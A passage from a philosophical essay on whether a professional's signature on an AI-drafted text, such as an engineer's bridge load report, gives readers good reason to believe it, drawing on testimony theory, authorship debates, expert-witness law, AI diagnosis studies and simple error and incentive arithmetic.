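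### Telling as taking responsibility

The best philosophical support for the view comes from the assurance theory of testimony, which Richard Moran set out in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). Suppose a councillor overhears the bridge engineer muttering to herself that the bridge will be fine. Her remark is evidence of what she thinks, much as driving her own car across would be. When she tells the council that the bridge can carry 18 tonnes, she also takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, and Moran holds that this act makes her words a reason to believe it. The councillors then believe her as well as the statement. Moran, who developed the idea from the philosopher Angus Ross, regards this kind of reason as essentially different from ordinary evidence. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) describes telling as inviting hearers to trust the speaker, which is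 different from influencing the evidence available to them.

Moran and Hinchman wrote about people telling each other things, but their theory extends easily to AI drafting. On their view, the reason to believe a speaker comes from something she does, and she can do it with words that somebody else supplied, just as a bride can make a vow by repeating it after the registrar.

The same theory suggests why a model's output is not testimony until someone adopts it. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model trained on human writing inherits what testimony has produced but lacks the standing of a speaker who takes responsibility, though this may change when a person or institution takes up the output. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) adds that a machine's ability to generate a sentence does not alone give people a reason to vouch for it. On the assurance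 theory, the eleven pages that the engineer receives from the model become testimony, and specifically her testimony, when she signs them.

An engineer's signature on a text doesn't by itself give the council a good reason to believe it. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, distinguishes two steps in Moran's account. Assurance is enough to make the speaker's words a reason for belief, but whether that reason is a good one depends on the speaker's sincerity and, as Moran puts it, "on his having discharged his epistemic responsibilities". An engineer who signs a text without reading it therefore gives the council a reason to believe it, but not a good one.

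Schmitt also finds Moran's comparison between assuring and promising weaker than it looks. If a neighbour promises to weed the garden and the promise is accepted, he is bound by it even if he promised carelessly. But by Moran's own account, a careless assurance about a bridge gives the council no good reason to think that the bridge will hold. This matters for the sign-off view, which draws much of its appeal from contracts, where a signature creates the obligation that the contract describes. Signing a report that says a bridge will hold does not make the bridge any stronger.

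Schmitt goes further and doubts that assurance by itself gives anyone a reason to believe, as opposed to a practical reason to trust. A five-year guarantee on a boiler gives a buyer a practical reason to choose it, since he can get his money back, but it suggests that the boiler is good only if makers of bad boilers would hesitate to offer the guarantee. If Schmitt is right, the engineer's signature supports belief only as far as it is evidence that she checked. The sign-off view could still be right, but it would then depend on what signers usually do before they sign.

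Schmitt notes another difference between promises and assurances. A lukewarm promise binds as firmly as an emphatic one, but a firm assurance gives a better reason to believe than a hesitant one. So the engineer can vouch for her thickness readings without reservation and say much less about the cause of the cracks. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) turns this into a rule for individual claims. A researcher may present a model's claim as warranted only if a person has completed the required verification and at least one person is responsible for the claim. If verification shows that the claim lacks support, the researcher must drop it or revise it, and the revised claim needs its own verification. If the result is mixed, the researcher may still report it with its limitations. The same rules apply whoever or whatever produced the claim.

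A single signature at the end of a report conveys none of this detail. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a response to Moran, proposes that listeners use evidence to interpret what a speaker is taking responsibility for. The councillors see one name under eleven pages, so they will naturally take it to cover every sentence.

### Authors who write nothing

Senior scientists already put their names to papers that other people wrote. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues from this practice. In its example, Professor Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, the idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some representative citations. Charlie writes a draft. Smith evaluates it, suggests changes, reviews the new version and adds her name as senior author. Professor Jones does the same with a language model, which she also calls Charlie, and signs as the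 only author. The paper argues that Smith counts as an author of her paper, and that if she does, Jones counts as an author of hers. It follows that Jones is an author, although she wrote none of the words.

Hurshman and colleagues defend the first premise by citing medical journals' authorship criteria, under which a person can qualify as an author by critically reviewing a draft she did not write. They mention a 2021 paper on modelling COVID-19 vaccination that had more than 15,000 coauthors. If every author had to write some of the words, thousands of people who collected and interpreted the data would lose their credit. The second premise rests on the two professors having made the same contributions. Someone who rejects the conclusion must either find a relevant difference between them or deny that Smith is an author. Hurshman and colleagues accept that the criteria might need to change,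 but then many human researchers would lose their authorship along with Jones.

The analogy holds only if Jones supplies the idea, supervises the drafting, engages critically with the content, and checks the argument, the citations and whether the paper contributes anything to its field. She must also approve the final version, accept responsibility for it and disclose what the model did. On this account, a person who submits a model's draft without vetting it is not an author, and Hurshman and colleagues call it dishonest and even dangerous for that person to claim authorship.

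They also consider the objection that a text needs an intention behind it, which a model may not have. They answer that Jones supplies the intention when she assents to the draft as an expression of what she wants to say. They concede that her contribution is probably less authorial than that of someone who conceives and writes a whole paper alone. But they think the fair comparison is with Smith, who didn't write anything either.

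All of this concerns who counts as an author. Hurshman and colleagues do not set out to answer whether readers should believe what Jones signs, but their analogy bears on that question because readers do believe papers like Smith's. If they are right to do so, and Jones does not differ from Smith in any way that matters, readers should believe Jones too.

### The physics paper with 99 authors

A more extreme precedent is the physics article whose 99 coauthors Hardwig described as laypeople towards each other. It reported how often a beam of high-energy light produced charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five regional groups then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. One group, on the West Coast, spent about 60 person-years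 analysing a third of the data. Hardwig got these details from William Bugg, a member of the team, and adds that many coauthors on such an article will not even know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

Only a few of the 99 wrote the three-and-a-half-page text. The rest signed words they had not written, about work they had mostly not done. Hardwig thought the result was still knowledge, and he left readers to choose between two explanations. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows it.

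Hardwig adds details in a footnote that weaken what looks like strong support for the sign-off view. According to Bugg, the people who had worked most closely with the data, and so understood it best, wrote only a draft. The team then met to argue about substance, including the techniques for analysing the data, and about how to make the article clear to other physicists. Not all the signers had written the text, but the people who had done the work could object to what the text said about it.

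If the physicists had given their measurements to a language model, asked it for three and a half pages, and then held the same meeting, they would have lost little. If a model had instead replaced the West Coast group, the article could have carried nearly the same list of names, but nobody at the meeting could have defended the analysis of that third of the data unless someone had checked it or tested the model thoroughly on that kind of work. Hardwig's example therefore supports signing a text that one did not write, but gives much less support to signing a finding that nobody made.

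### Relying on a junior and relying on a model

Smith doesn't check everything Charlie does. If he ran a complicated statistical analysis that she can't follow, she takes his word for it. This is reasonable because he has seen the data, can explain to a referee what he did, and has a career that a faked analysis would end. A model cannot be blamed, and it may have no information beyond what Jones typed in and what it learned in training. So when Smith relies on Charlie for work she can't check, her case differs from Jones's, and the second premise fails.

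Hurshman and colleagues accept much of this. They hope the human Charlie can be trusted to avoid stupid mistakes but think the model cannot, so Jones has to examine the draft more critically than Smith does. They cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT, writing medical papers, got only 7% of its references right and invented 47% of them. That figure is now badly out of date, but they also cite a clinical note-taking system that made errors 1–2% of the time, about as often as people do. Their main point does not depend on the error rate. Because the model cannot be accountable for its share of the paper, Jones may have to vouch for every part, including what the model produced. They find it paradoxical that a responsible Jones would then be, in a sense, more of an author than Smith.

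This reply preserves the analogy but gives up much of the value of senior authorship, which is that Smith can sign a paper containing work beyond her own competence. If Jones must be able to vouch for everything, she can use the model only for work she could have judged herself. The bridge engineer can sign a load calculation that she is able to work through, but she cannot justify signing a fatigue analysis beyond her competence by pointing out that senior scientists sign for their postdocs' statistics.

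Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, challenges the same assumption by arguing that many human authors can't take responsibility for their papers either. Taking responsibility, in the sense he discusses, means being able to assert a paper's conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods. In large medical studies, often no one can do this for the whole paper. Levy sees three options. Journals could stop requiring responsibility, in which case they may have to admit AI systems as authors. They could enforce the requirement and exclude many people. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution, which he thinks would disturb current practice least.

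Levy is right that nobody can reasonably demand that each signer answer for everything. But his third option still requires someone to answer for each contribution, and nobody answers for the model's unless a person takes it over. Physicists recently tried a sort of proxy. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, writing in the *Morning Star*, describe a theoretical physics preprint from February 2026 that listed an OpenAI employee, Kevin Weil, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which his four coauthors had used extensively. Critics can now complain to Weil too, but they can get an explanation of the model's part only if he or one of the physicists has understood it.

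A defender of sign-off might reply that the model can explain the part it wrote. Current models often answer follow-up questions better than a postdoc would, and if a councillor asks why the limit is 18 tonnes and not 25, the engineer can ask the model. If she follows the answer and can test it, she has learned the reasons from the model. If she can't follow it, she is passing messages between the council and a program that the council could have consulted without her.

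### Whether writing is part of the thinking

The sign-off view treats writing a text and judging it as separate jobs, which the philosopher P.D. Magnus disputes in a blog post, *On writing and thinking* (2024). He recalls students who hand in a bad essay and insist that they understand the topic. More often than not, he thinks, their failure to express it shows that they don't. In his view, people tend to start with a murky understanding that becomes clear as they write, and what they end up believing depends on the argument they construct along the way. He concludes that "outsourcing the writing is outsourcing the thinking". Schwitzgebel's argument, discussed above, was about what readers can learn from an expert's own words, while Magnus's is about what experts fail to learn when they don't have to find the words themselves.

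Magnus considers a counterexample. The mathematician Terence Tao has suggested that mathematicians should be able to give an AI system a sketch of a proof and get back a finished paper. Magnus answers that Tao's proposal also has the AI write a formal version of the proof, which a separate program that is not a language model can verify. Philosophers mostly have no such check, and their thesis often changes as they spell out the argument.

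A bridge report falls somewhere between the two. The engineer can work out the load limit from a formula and a set of readings before anyone writes a sentence. Her advice on whether the cracks matter, or how soon someone should inspect the bridge again, is more like philosophy, because she may not know quite what she thinks until she has to justify it. If Magnus is right, she should write that advice herself. But people can also clarify their thinking in other ways, as the physicists did when they argued in a meeting. A signer who skips the writing needs some other way to test her claims, and reading a fluent draft at her desk tests them very little.

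Kato (2026), in *An author's approval has a history*, describes how this can go wrong even when AI only polishes the text. English is not Kato's first language, and AI makes the sentences clearer and more natural, but sometimes it makes "my writing better and my argument worse". Kato could notice this because the argument existed before the AI changed the text. An engineer who got both her prose and her argument from the model would have had no earlier version to compare.

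### The mouthpiece rule

American courts had to decide how far one expert may vouch for another's work long before experts had language models. In 1981 officials discovered industrial solvents in the water supply of Elkhart, Indiana. The federal environmental agency cleaned up the wells and sued several companies for the cost. One of them, Dura, argued that another manufacturer, CTS, should pay a share. That depended on whether groundwater from beneath a CTS plant 3,000 feet away could have reached the wells in the late 1970s. Dura's only expert witness, a hydrogeologist named Nicholas Valkenburg, concluded that it could. His conclusion relied on mathematical models that colleagues at his consulting firm had run, and he admitted under questioning that he was not an expert in those models. The trial judge barred him from testifying, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

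In *Dura Automotive Systems of Indiana, Inc. v. CTS Corporation*, Posner (2002) wrote for the majority that a scientist, however well credentialed, is "not permitted to be the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty". An expert may still use assistants, who normally need not testify, and may rely on other experts, as a physician relies on an x-ray. The difficulty arises when the assistants exercise professional judgement that the witness cannot assess, and the soundness of that judgement is in dispute. Posner gives the example of a chest surgeon, who is competent to testify that a cancer was too advanced for surgery. If the surgeon adds that the radiologist should have found the cancer sooner, he is just parroting a radiologist.

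Valkenburg's colleagues had adapted their models to conditions twenty years in the past, which required many discretionary choices. Posner expected a firm working for Dura to make such choices in Dura's favour. Valkenburg could not explain or defend them, so without his colleagues his testimony "would have rested on air". Posner said the case might have been different if the firm had used the same software for the routine job of mapping the current flow.

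Judge Diane Wood dissented. All experts rely on other people's expertise, she wrote, so cautious parties would feel compelled to name a second expert to back the first and a third to back the second. Lawyers can say that a legal database is widely accepted without knowing how its programmers wrote it. She also thought the majority was worried about the wrong judgement. Valkenburg himself had chosen to raise the assumed pumping rate from 5 to 6 million gallons a day and to change two other inputs, and CTS had spent much of a four-day deposition questioning him on those decisions. When his colleagues ran the same software with the agency's inputs, it placed the CTS plants outside the area that fed the wells, so the disputed conclusion came from choices he could defend. Four judges, including Wood, voted to rehear the case before the full court, but the petition failed.

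Wood and Posner disagreed about the result, but neither would have let a witness vouch for a contested judgement that only someone else could defend. Wood accepted that a theoretical economist may not act as the mouthpiece of an econometrician. She and Posner disagreed about which judgement mattered in this case, and about who had to show that it was open to dispute. The bridge engineer is in a worse position than Valkenburg, because Dura could have named the modellers as witnesses in time, whereas there is no human expert behind the model for the council to call.

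### The questions a signer must answer

The assurance theory, the senior-author analogy and the mouthpiece rule all point to a similar requirement. A signature gives readers good reason to believe a claim only if the signer can, without asking the model, answer the questions on which the claim's truth depends. We can call this the answerability test. The engineer may still use her notes, instruments and the published tables.

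Wood's worry about an endless series of experts shows that the test can't include every question. The engineer does not have to know how the model works, why it wrote "adequate" where she would have put "sufficient", or how the steel's manufacturer tested it. Posner's distinction between routine work and discretionary judgement helps to pick out the questions that remain:

1. Where does each claim come from: her own observation, a calculation she has followed, a standard reference, or only the draft?
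2. Where a competent colleague could have chosen differently and reached another conclusion, why did she choose as she did?
3. What new fact would change the conclusion, and by roughly how much?
4. What did she not examine?

An engineer who used the model to polish her English can answer all of these. If the model composed the report from her notes, she will get stuck on the first question at the sentence about temperature and cracks, and she can then inspect the cracks or delete the sentence. If the model supplied the figure of 18 tonnes, whether she can defend it depends on what she did next. If she worked through the calculation, saw that it averaged the thickness readings, and replaced the average with the worst reading, she can defend the resulting figure as well as if she had designed the calculation herself. In this case the sign-off view seems right, and more sensible than a strict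 reading of "responsible charge", which would fault her for not having designed it.

If the figure depends on metal fatigue, which she never studied, she fails on the second and third questions. She could still sign honestly by writing that the figure came from a model and that she cannot assess it. But she would then be vouching only for what the model produced, and the council would have no one vouching that the figure is right for the bridge. Alternatively, a fatigue specialist could check that part and sign for it, which is Levy's local responsibility.

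The test is weaker when only laypeople apply it. An engineer could have the model coach her on the council's likely questions, and she might sound convincing for a whole evening. A second engineer would probably expose her lack of understanding with a few follow-up questions, so the test works best when the signer expects that someone competent may question her.

It can also mislead in the opposite case, when the signer is very good. An experienced engineer who never checked the model's calculation may reconstruct a sound justification for 18 tonnes on the spot, because she knows how such calculations go. If the model copied one plate's thickness as 12 millimetres when her notebook has 9, she will give a fluent and sensible defence of the wrong number. Only the first question would catch this, and only if she opens the notebook to answer it.

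## The view that only the accuracy of the text matters

On the accuracy view, a text deserves belief if the process behind it usually yields true statements. It doesn't matter who chose the words or whether the signer could defend them, except where that affects how often such texts are right. Suppose two engineers each submit reports setting load limits for a hundred old bridges. One works by hand, can answer any question about her reports, and gets ten limits wrong. The other signs whatever a language model gives him, can explain very little of it, and gets two wrong. On this view, a county that hires the first engineer because she can defend her work is plainly making a mistake, since it will post eight more wrong limits than if it had hired the second.

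Most people already care only about accuracy when it comes to arithmetic. A shopkeeper who adds up long columns by hand, because he understands addition but not electronics, will get more totals wrong than one who uses a calculator. A signer can also give a good defence of a wrong number, as with the miscopied plate thickness. If the town wants a true number, asking how well the signer can discuss it seems an indirect way to get one.

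### A teacher who does not believe her own lesson

Many philosophers have compared testimony to a bucket brigade, in which nobody can pass on water they don't have. Likewise, a speaker can't give a listener knowledge that the speaker lacks. Jennifer Lackey argues against this view in *Learning from Words* (2008). Her best-known case is Stella, a devout creationist schoolteacher. Stella rejects evolution on faith, but she admits that the scientific evidence favours it and thinks teachers should teach what the evidence supports. She consults good sources, prepares careful notes, and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so on the usual definitions she doesn't know it. Lackey holds that Stella's pupils nevertheless come to know it.

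Lackey concludes that the speaker's statement has to be reliable, whatever the speaker believes. On her statement view of testimony, a listener knows something from a speaker's statement only if the statement is reliable, the listener's belief is true and based on what the statement says, and the listener has no unanswered reason to doubt it. Stella's statement is reliable because, roughly, she would have taught something else if the evidence had supported it.

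Lackey was writing about people, but her example of Stella extends easily to AI drafting. An engineer who signs a fatigue calculation that she cannot assess has no well-founded belief of her own about it. If the model's calculations are reliable and she passes them on faithfully, the councillors may be in the same position as Stella's pupils.

Stella's case shows that a signer need not believe what she signs, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to know whether the claim is true. Biologists found out how humans evolved, and Stella's library books passed on what they knew, so Hardwig's chain still ends with people who have the evidence. When a model works out the load limit for this one bridge, nobody has that knowledge.

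Another of Lackey's cases comes closer. Bertha lies compulsively about the animals she sees, and a surgeon who cannot cure the lying alters her perception so that the two faults cancel out. When she sees a deer, she takes it for a horse, and then lies by saying that she saw a deer. Her beliefs are false and she means to deceive, yet what she says about animals is always right. A friend who knew about the operation could learn from her that there were deer in the wood, though he would be using her more as a measuring instrument than as a witness. A neighbour who knew only that she was a liar would have no reason to believe her, even though her statements would be just as reliable for him.

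### How to tell that a process is reliable

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), asked when scientists may believe the results of computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a researcher may believe the result of such a simulation if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

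She still needs reasons to think that it does, and Durán and Formanek name four sources. In most laboratories, verification and validation come first. Programmers check that the software solves its equations correctly, and scientists compare its results with measurements. The second source is robustness analysis, which means changing the assumptions or using a different model to see whether the result still holds. The third is the simulation's history of successful and unsuccessful uses, which counts for or against it. The fourth is expert knowledge, because specialists can judge whether the simulation's assumptions and results fit what they know of the subject.

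All four could be applied to the bridge, although Durán and Formanek did not discuss language models. Engineers could park lorries of known weight on a sample of old bridges, measure how far the steel bends, and compare the results with the model's figures. They could give the model the same notes in a different order. If its answer changed from 18 tonnes to 23, the council would know that something was wrong without understanding the software. The county could keep a record of past reports that turned out badly. An expert on old steel could judge whether the model's assumptions make sense. Computational reliabilism therefore needs human experts as testers, as does Ortmann's defence of AlphaFold2.

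Amber Ross reaches a similar position in *AI and the expert* (2022) by comparing reliance on opaque AI with a layperson's deference to a specialist. Ross thinks people demand transparency from AI mainly to establish that it is trustworthy. On this view, if they can establish that by other means, they may sometimes be right to use a system whose workings nobody can explain.

### Models against doctors

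All this would matter little if models were usually worse than the experts who sign their drafts. The most direct comparisons come from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors and a coordinating program decides what to ask or test next. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%.

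The test was harder than the multiple-choice exams that models have long passed. For the 2025 preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 published cases into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI system began with a short description of the patient and had to request any further findings from a separate model that held the case file. Dominic King, who heads the health unit at Microsoft AI, explained this design in a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." In the preprint, the AI system's tests also cost less than the doctors' tests did.

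The gap depends partly on who the doctors were. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and that the physicians were not specialists working together, as they often would on such cases in a hospital. Journals also tend to publish unusual cases, so the doctors' 36% score is a poor guide to how often a family doctor is right about everyday complaints. The emergency cases partly address this concern, and the system's lead on them was 33 points, compared with 47 on the journal cases.

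An earlier study used real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. With 76 patients, the difference is about nine people. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) adds that the model worked from text alone, while a clinician must also consider images, sounds and the patient's behavior. David Reich of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, who took no part in the research, called the model quite accurate but said it was an open question how to use it in clinical work to improve care.

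In spring 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues found that models were good at the final diagnosis but weaker at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms (HealthDay, *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). That list would be very useful to a doctor deciding whether to overrule a model, because it shows which alternatives the model ruled out. Newer models may be better at differential diagnosis.

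On some questions, a model can be right far more often than a licensed professional working alone, as the accuracy view assumes. But those questions have an answer key, and none of the studies compared a model's unedited text with the same text after an expert had reviewed and signed it. Microsoft's researchers plan to test the system next on sorting patients in the emergency waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital.

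### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model's draft is wrong with probability e. The expert who reviews it catches a share c of the wrong drafts and puts them right. She also "corrects" a share s of the drafts that were right, and so spoils them. After her review the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

The left-hand part counts errors she missed, and the right-hand part counts errors she introduced. In an invented example, the model errs in 4% of drafts, and the expert catches half of those errors but spoils 2% of the good drafts. She leaves 2% of all drafts wrong and makes another 1.92% wrong herself, so the final error rate is 3.92%. Her work has reduced the number of wrong reports by less than one in a thousand.

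The expert's review lowers the error rate only if she removes more errors than she adds, so ec must be greater than (1 − e)s, or equivalently, c/s must be greater than (1 − e)/e. If the model errs 4% of the time, she has to be more than 24 times as likely to correct a wrong draft as to spoil a right one. In the example she is 25 times as likely, so her review lowers the error rate slightly. The table shows how the same expert's review affects drafts from a worse model and a better one.

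| Model's error rate | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| 4% | 2% | 1.92% | 3.92% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.98% | 2.48% |

The expert's skill is the same in every row, but she nearly halves the errors of the poor model and more than doubles those of the good one. With these values of c and s, she adds more errors than she removes once the model's error rate falls below about 3.85%. If models keep improving, an expert who helps today may do harm in a few years without becoming any worse at her job. Microsoft's hard cases are a more realistic example. With a system that is wrong 17% of the time, a reviewing doctor would reduce errors if she were more than about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. The study does not show whether a generalist would manage that, because the share of cases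 she solves alone does not determine how well she judges someone else's answer.

The formula counts all errors alike, but a council should mind much more about a limit that is too high than about one that is too low and sends lorries the long way round. Suppose every error the engineer introduces is cautious, every error she catches is dangerous, and a dangerous error is ten times as bad as a cautious one. Then her review is worth having even with the 1% model, although it leaves more of the reports wrong. She removes dangerous errors from 0.5% of reports, which is as good as removing cautious errors from 5%, and adds cautious errors to 1.98%.

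She can also avoid spoiling good drafts by checking before she changes them. If a figure looks odd, she can measure the plate again or call a colleague, so a false alarm takes an afternoon but doesn't make the text less accurate. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and spoils only 0.5% of good drafts would lower the 4% model's error rate to 0.88%. The result depends on c and s, and the studies discussed below try to measure how well experts catch a model's mistakes.

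If the engineer gets 10% of her limits wrong when she works without a model, the arithmetic suggests that the council should prefer the reviewed report, with 3.92% wrong, to her unaided judgement. But the council has almost no reason to prefer the reviewed report to the raw draft. With the 1% model, it would do better to ask her to sign the draft unchanged, though that is an uncomfortable thing to ask of a professional.

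The council would still need the engineer, however, because the model's error rate is 4% only when someone competent has given it good readings, and she took those readings. If the clerk uploaded a few photographs from the riverbank instead, the rate might be 30%. Even on the accuracy view, the engineer's work is worth her fee, but most of its value may come from the readings she takes under the bridge before the draft exists.

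### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Before anyone asked a similar question about AI, philosophers were debating whether, when someone knows far more than you do, you should add her opinion to your own reasons or replace them with it. Linda Zagzebski defends replacing them, which philosophers call preemption. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers whether people should treat AI this way. He starts from Christoph Jäger's definition, on which an authority for a person is, roughly, someone whom that person correctly believes to be much better placed to know about a subject and able and willing to help. If an authority must have beliefs, as Goldman holds, current AI may not qualify. If an authority needs only a better position and a good record, Lange thinks some systems may qualify.

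The case for preemption is that deferring only partly to a source reduces accuracy. If a source is right more often than you are, then departing from it for your own reasons will more often take you from truth to error than from error to truth. In the formula, (1 − e)s is the accuracy lost when the engineer changes sentences that were already correct.

Lange still rejects preemption, because he thinks the usual objections to it are stronger for AI. No authority has considered everything, but a user impressed by a system's record may assume that it has already considered her reasons. A human adviser who is out of her depth often hesitates or contradicts herself, but Lange says AI systems show no such signs. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no reasons left if the verdict is questioned. As with Koskinen's argument, some of this fits language models less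 well than image classifiers. A language model can also express doubt when asked, though nobody should assume its doubts are as well founded as a careful engineer's.

He proposes that a user should treat the output of a recognised AI authority as one reason among others, though usually a weighty one. She defers to it by default, but holds back if the claim lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees, or if she has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. In practice this is closer to preemption with exceptions than to weighing all the evidence, since in ordinary cases the user just accepts the answer. That seems to be a strength, because it limits her corrections to the cases where they are most likely to help.

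The review formula shows how much this can matter. Imagine 1,000 bridge reports. In 900 the bridge is of a familiar type and the model errs 1% of the time, so nine reports are wrong. In the other 100 the bridge is unusual and the model errs 31% of the time, so 31 more are wrong. The overall error rate is the same 4%, and an engineer with the same c and s who reviews all 1,000 leaves about 39 wrong. If she reviews only the unusual bridges, she leaves about 17 of those reports wrong, plus the nine on familiar bridges. That makes 26, a third fewer errors with a tenth of the reviewing. But she has to recognise which bridges are unusual, and this is the ability to know the limits of one's knowledge that Hardwig asked of a trustworthy expert.

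Councillors can use little of this. They don't know in which fields anyone has validated the model, and they have few independent grounds for judging claims about steel. Occasionally they know something relevant, such as that a gritting lorry hit the parapet last winter, after the engineer's visit. Otherwise a layperson's only evidence is the report and what they know about its source. Lange concludes that few current systems easily meet his requirements. He thinks narrow tools for medical imaging come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical trials and leave doctors a way to question odd results.

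Some philosophers think it is a mistake to compare AI with experts. Eloïse Boisseau, for example, objects in the abstract of the lecture *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon* that people "unscrupulously" present AI systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses. The engineer relies completely on her table of steel strengths, but nobody would say that the table had advised her, which is one reason someone might agree with Boisseau. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and they argue that Boisseau's objections fail. They regard AI as a new kind of case in which something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

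Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, offers a reason why the old categories fit badly. Instruments that learn make inferences that scientists used to make themselves, which blurs the line between instrument and agent even if we don't credit the system with agency in any strong sense. The model that averaged the thickness readings did something very like deciding which of two readings to use, which a thermometer does not do.

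Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests a way to address the practical question without settling this one. Bell would have philosophers model an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without redefining "testimony" or "authority" to include machines, and check which similarities matter to their conclusion. On Bell's reading, Ross's argument works this way because it relies on features that a specialist and an opaque program can share. For the council, the useful similarity is a record of being right. The model isn't motivated to keep a reputation, so the council cannot use any argument that depends on reputation. This more modest version of Majszak and Sartori's claim is easier to accept, but it gives the accuracy view less support, because a *potential* source of authority might still be a bad guide to this bridge.

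### What the council can know about the text

Even if the accuracy view is right about what makes a text worth believing, the councillors still have to find out whether their text is accurate, and Lackey's own theory requires this. She imagines a man who sees an alien drop a book in a forest. The book looks like a diary in English and describes how tigers ate some of the alien's companions. Lackey argues that even if the book is a reliable diary, written in English, and the story is true, the man is not justified in believing it, because he has no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries, write fiction, or use English words as we do. So she requires both that the statement be reliable and that the listener have some positive reason, independent of the statement, for accepting it.

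An expert's name used to provide that reason. What the councillors knew about the engineer was also evidence about how the work was done, because she did all of it. When a model does the calculation, the same facts still support the thickness readings, but they are much weaker evidence about everything that came after. The council can't learn anything about e from them, though it might learn something about c and s. But her licensing examination tested whether she could calculate a load, and finding a mistake in someone else's fluent calculation is a different skill.

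A defender of the accuracy view can answer that the council needs a record of accuracy, and that an engineer's name was only ever a crude substitute for one. If someone published the error rate of signed, model-drafted load reports for old steel bridges, laypeople could rely on that figure and ignore who drafted what. This seems right in principle, and the figure would be better evidence than most councils have ever had about their engineers.

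But such a figure would be hard to obtain. In *On trusting chatbots*, P.D. Magnus says that he readily believes a shop's website when it shows an item as out of stock, but doubts he could trust a chatbot even that far, because it has no single error rate for him to rely on. The rate varies with the system, the topic and the wording of the request, and companies keep changing the systems between one use and the next. Some of his other claims, such as that chatbots have no model of anything but discourse, are based on the systems of 2023 and look doubtful now. This one still holds, since the error rates of better models also vary by topic and their makers replace them more often. Lange's "validated domain" has the same problem. The council needs to know whether the domain is engineering, bridges, old steel bridges, or old steel bridges with blurred photographs, and the error rate could be different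 for each.

Errors are harder to detect in bridge reports than in medicine. It often becomes clear within days or weeks whether a doctor was right about a patient. Engineers build wide safety margins into a bridge, so a weight limit that is four tonnes too high may never cause a collapse, and the county would record the report as a success. Only tests with lorries of known weight on many bridges could show how often the model is wrong. These tests take months to arrange, and the engineer would probably be using a newer model by the time the results came in.

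## The view that penalties and oversight keep experts honest

Nobody publishes error rates for bridge reports, and the councillors cannot test their engineer's knowledge of metal fatigue. They might not need error rates or a test if they knew that engineers who sign unchecked drafts usually get caught, and that getting caught is ruinous. An engineer who knows this too will check the draft even if she doesn't care about the town. Rolin calls this the self-interest account of trust. It requires a layperson to believe that an expert looks after her own interests, and that her profession can detect mistakes, fraud and gross negligence and punish them severely enough to matter, but it doesn't require evidence of her character.

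Sociologists and historians have shown how much scientists care about reputation, grants and beating rival laboratories. *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science* (Frost-Arnold, 2008) describes how several philosophers responded. They argued that scientists need not be disinterested, because a community can organise itself so that its procedures cancel out its members' biases. Philip Kitcher calls such arrangements "epistemically well-designed social systems". By extension, a town could tolerate engineers who are tempted not to read what they sign, provided that the system around them makes it in their interest to read it.

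### When signing an unchecked draft pays

Suppose that the engineer works for a fixed fee, and that checking the model's eleven pages properly would take two days, which are worth $2,000 to her. If somebody finds out that she signed without checking, she will lose $50,000 in fines, legal costs and lost work. (All these figures are invented.) Call the saving S, the loss L, and the probability that skipping the check leads to exposure p. If she cares only about money, signing unchecked pays when

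S > p × L

or equivalently when p is below S/L. Here S/L is 4%. If she thinks the chance of exposure is 3%, she expects to lose $1,500 by skipping the check and to save $2,000, so she skips it.

The loss from exposure varies between experts. If exposure would end a career worth another $2 million in fees, the threshold drops to 0.1%, so almost any chance of getting caught is enough to make an engineer check. An engineer who retires next spring has much less to lose. An engineer who signs 50 unchecked reports a year, with a 1% chance of exposure each time, has about a 40% chance of being exposed at least once that year. But if she can pay the $50,000 and carry on working, she still comes out ahead, because she saves $100,000 a year and expects to lose $25,000.

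The condition also assumes that checking removes all the risk. If she catches only half of the model's errors, checking saves her half of the expected loss. The threshold then doubles to 8%, so the experts who are worst at checking have the least reason to do it.

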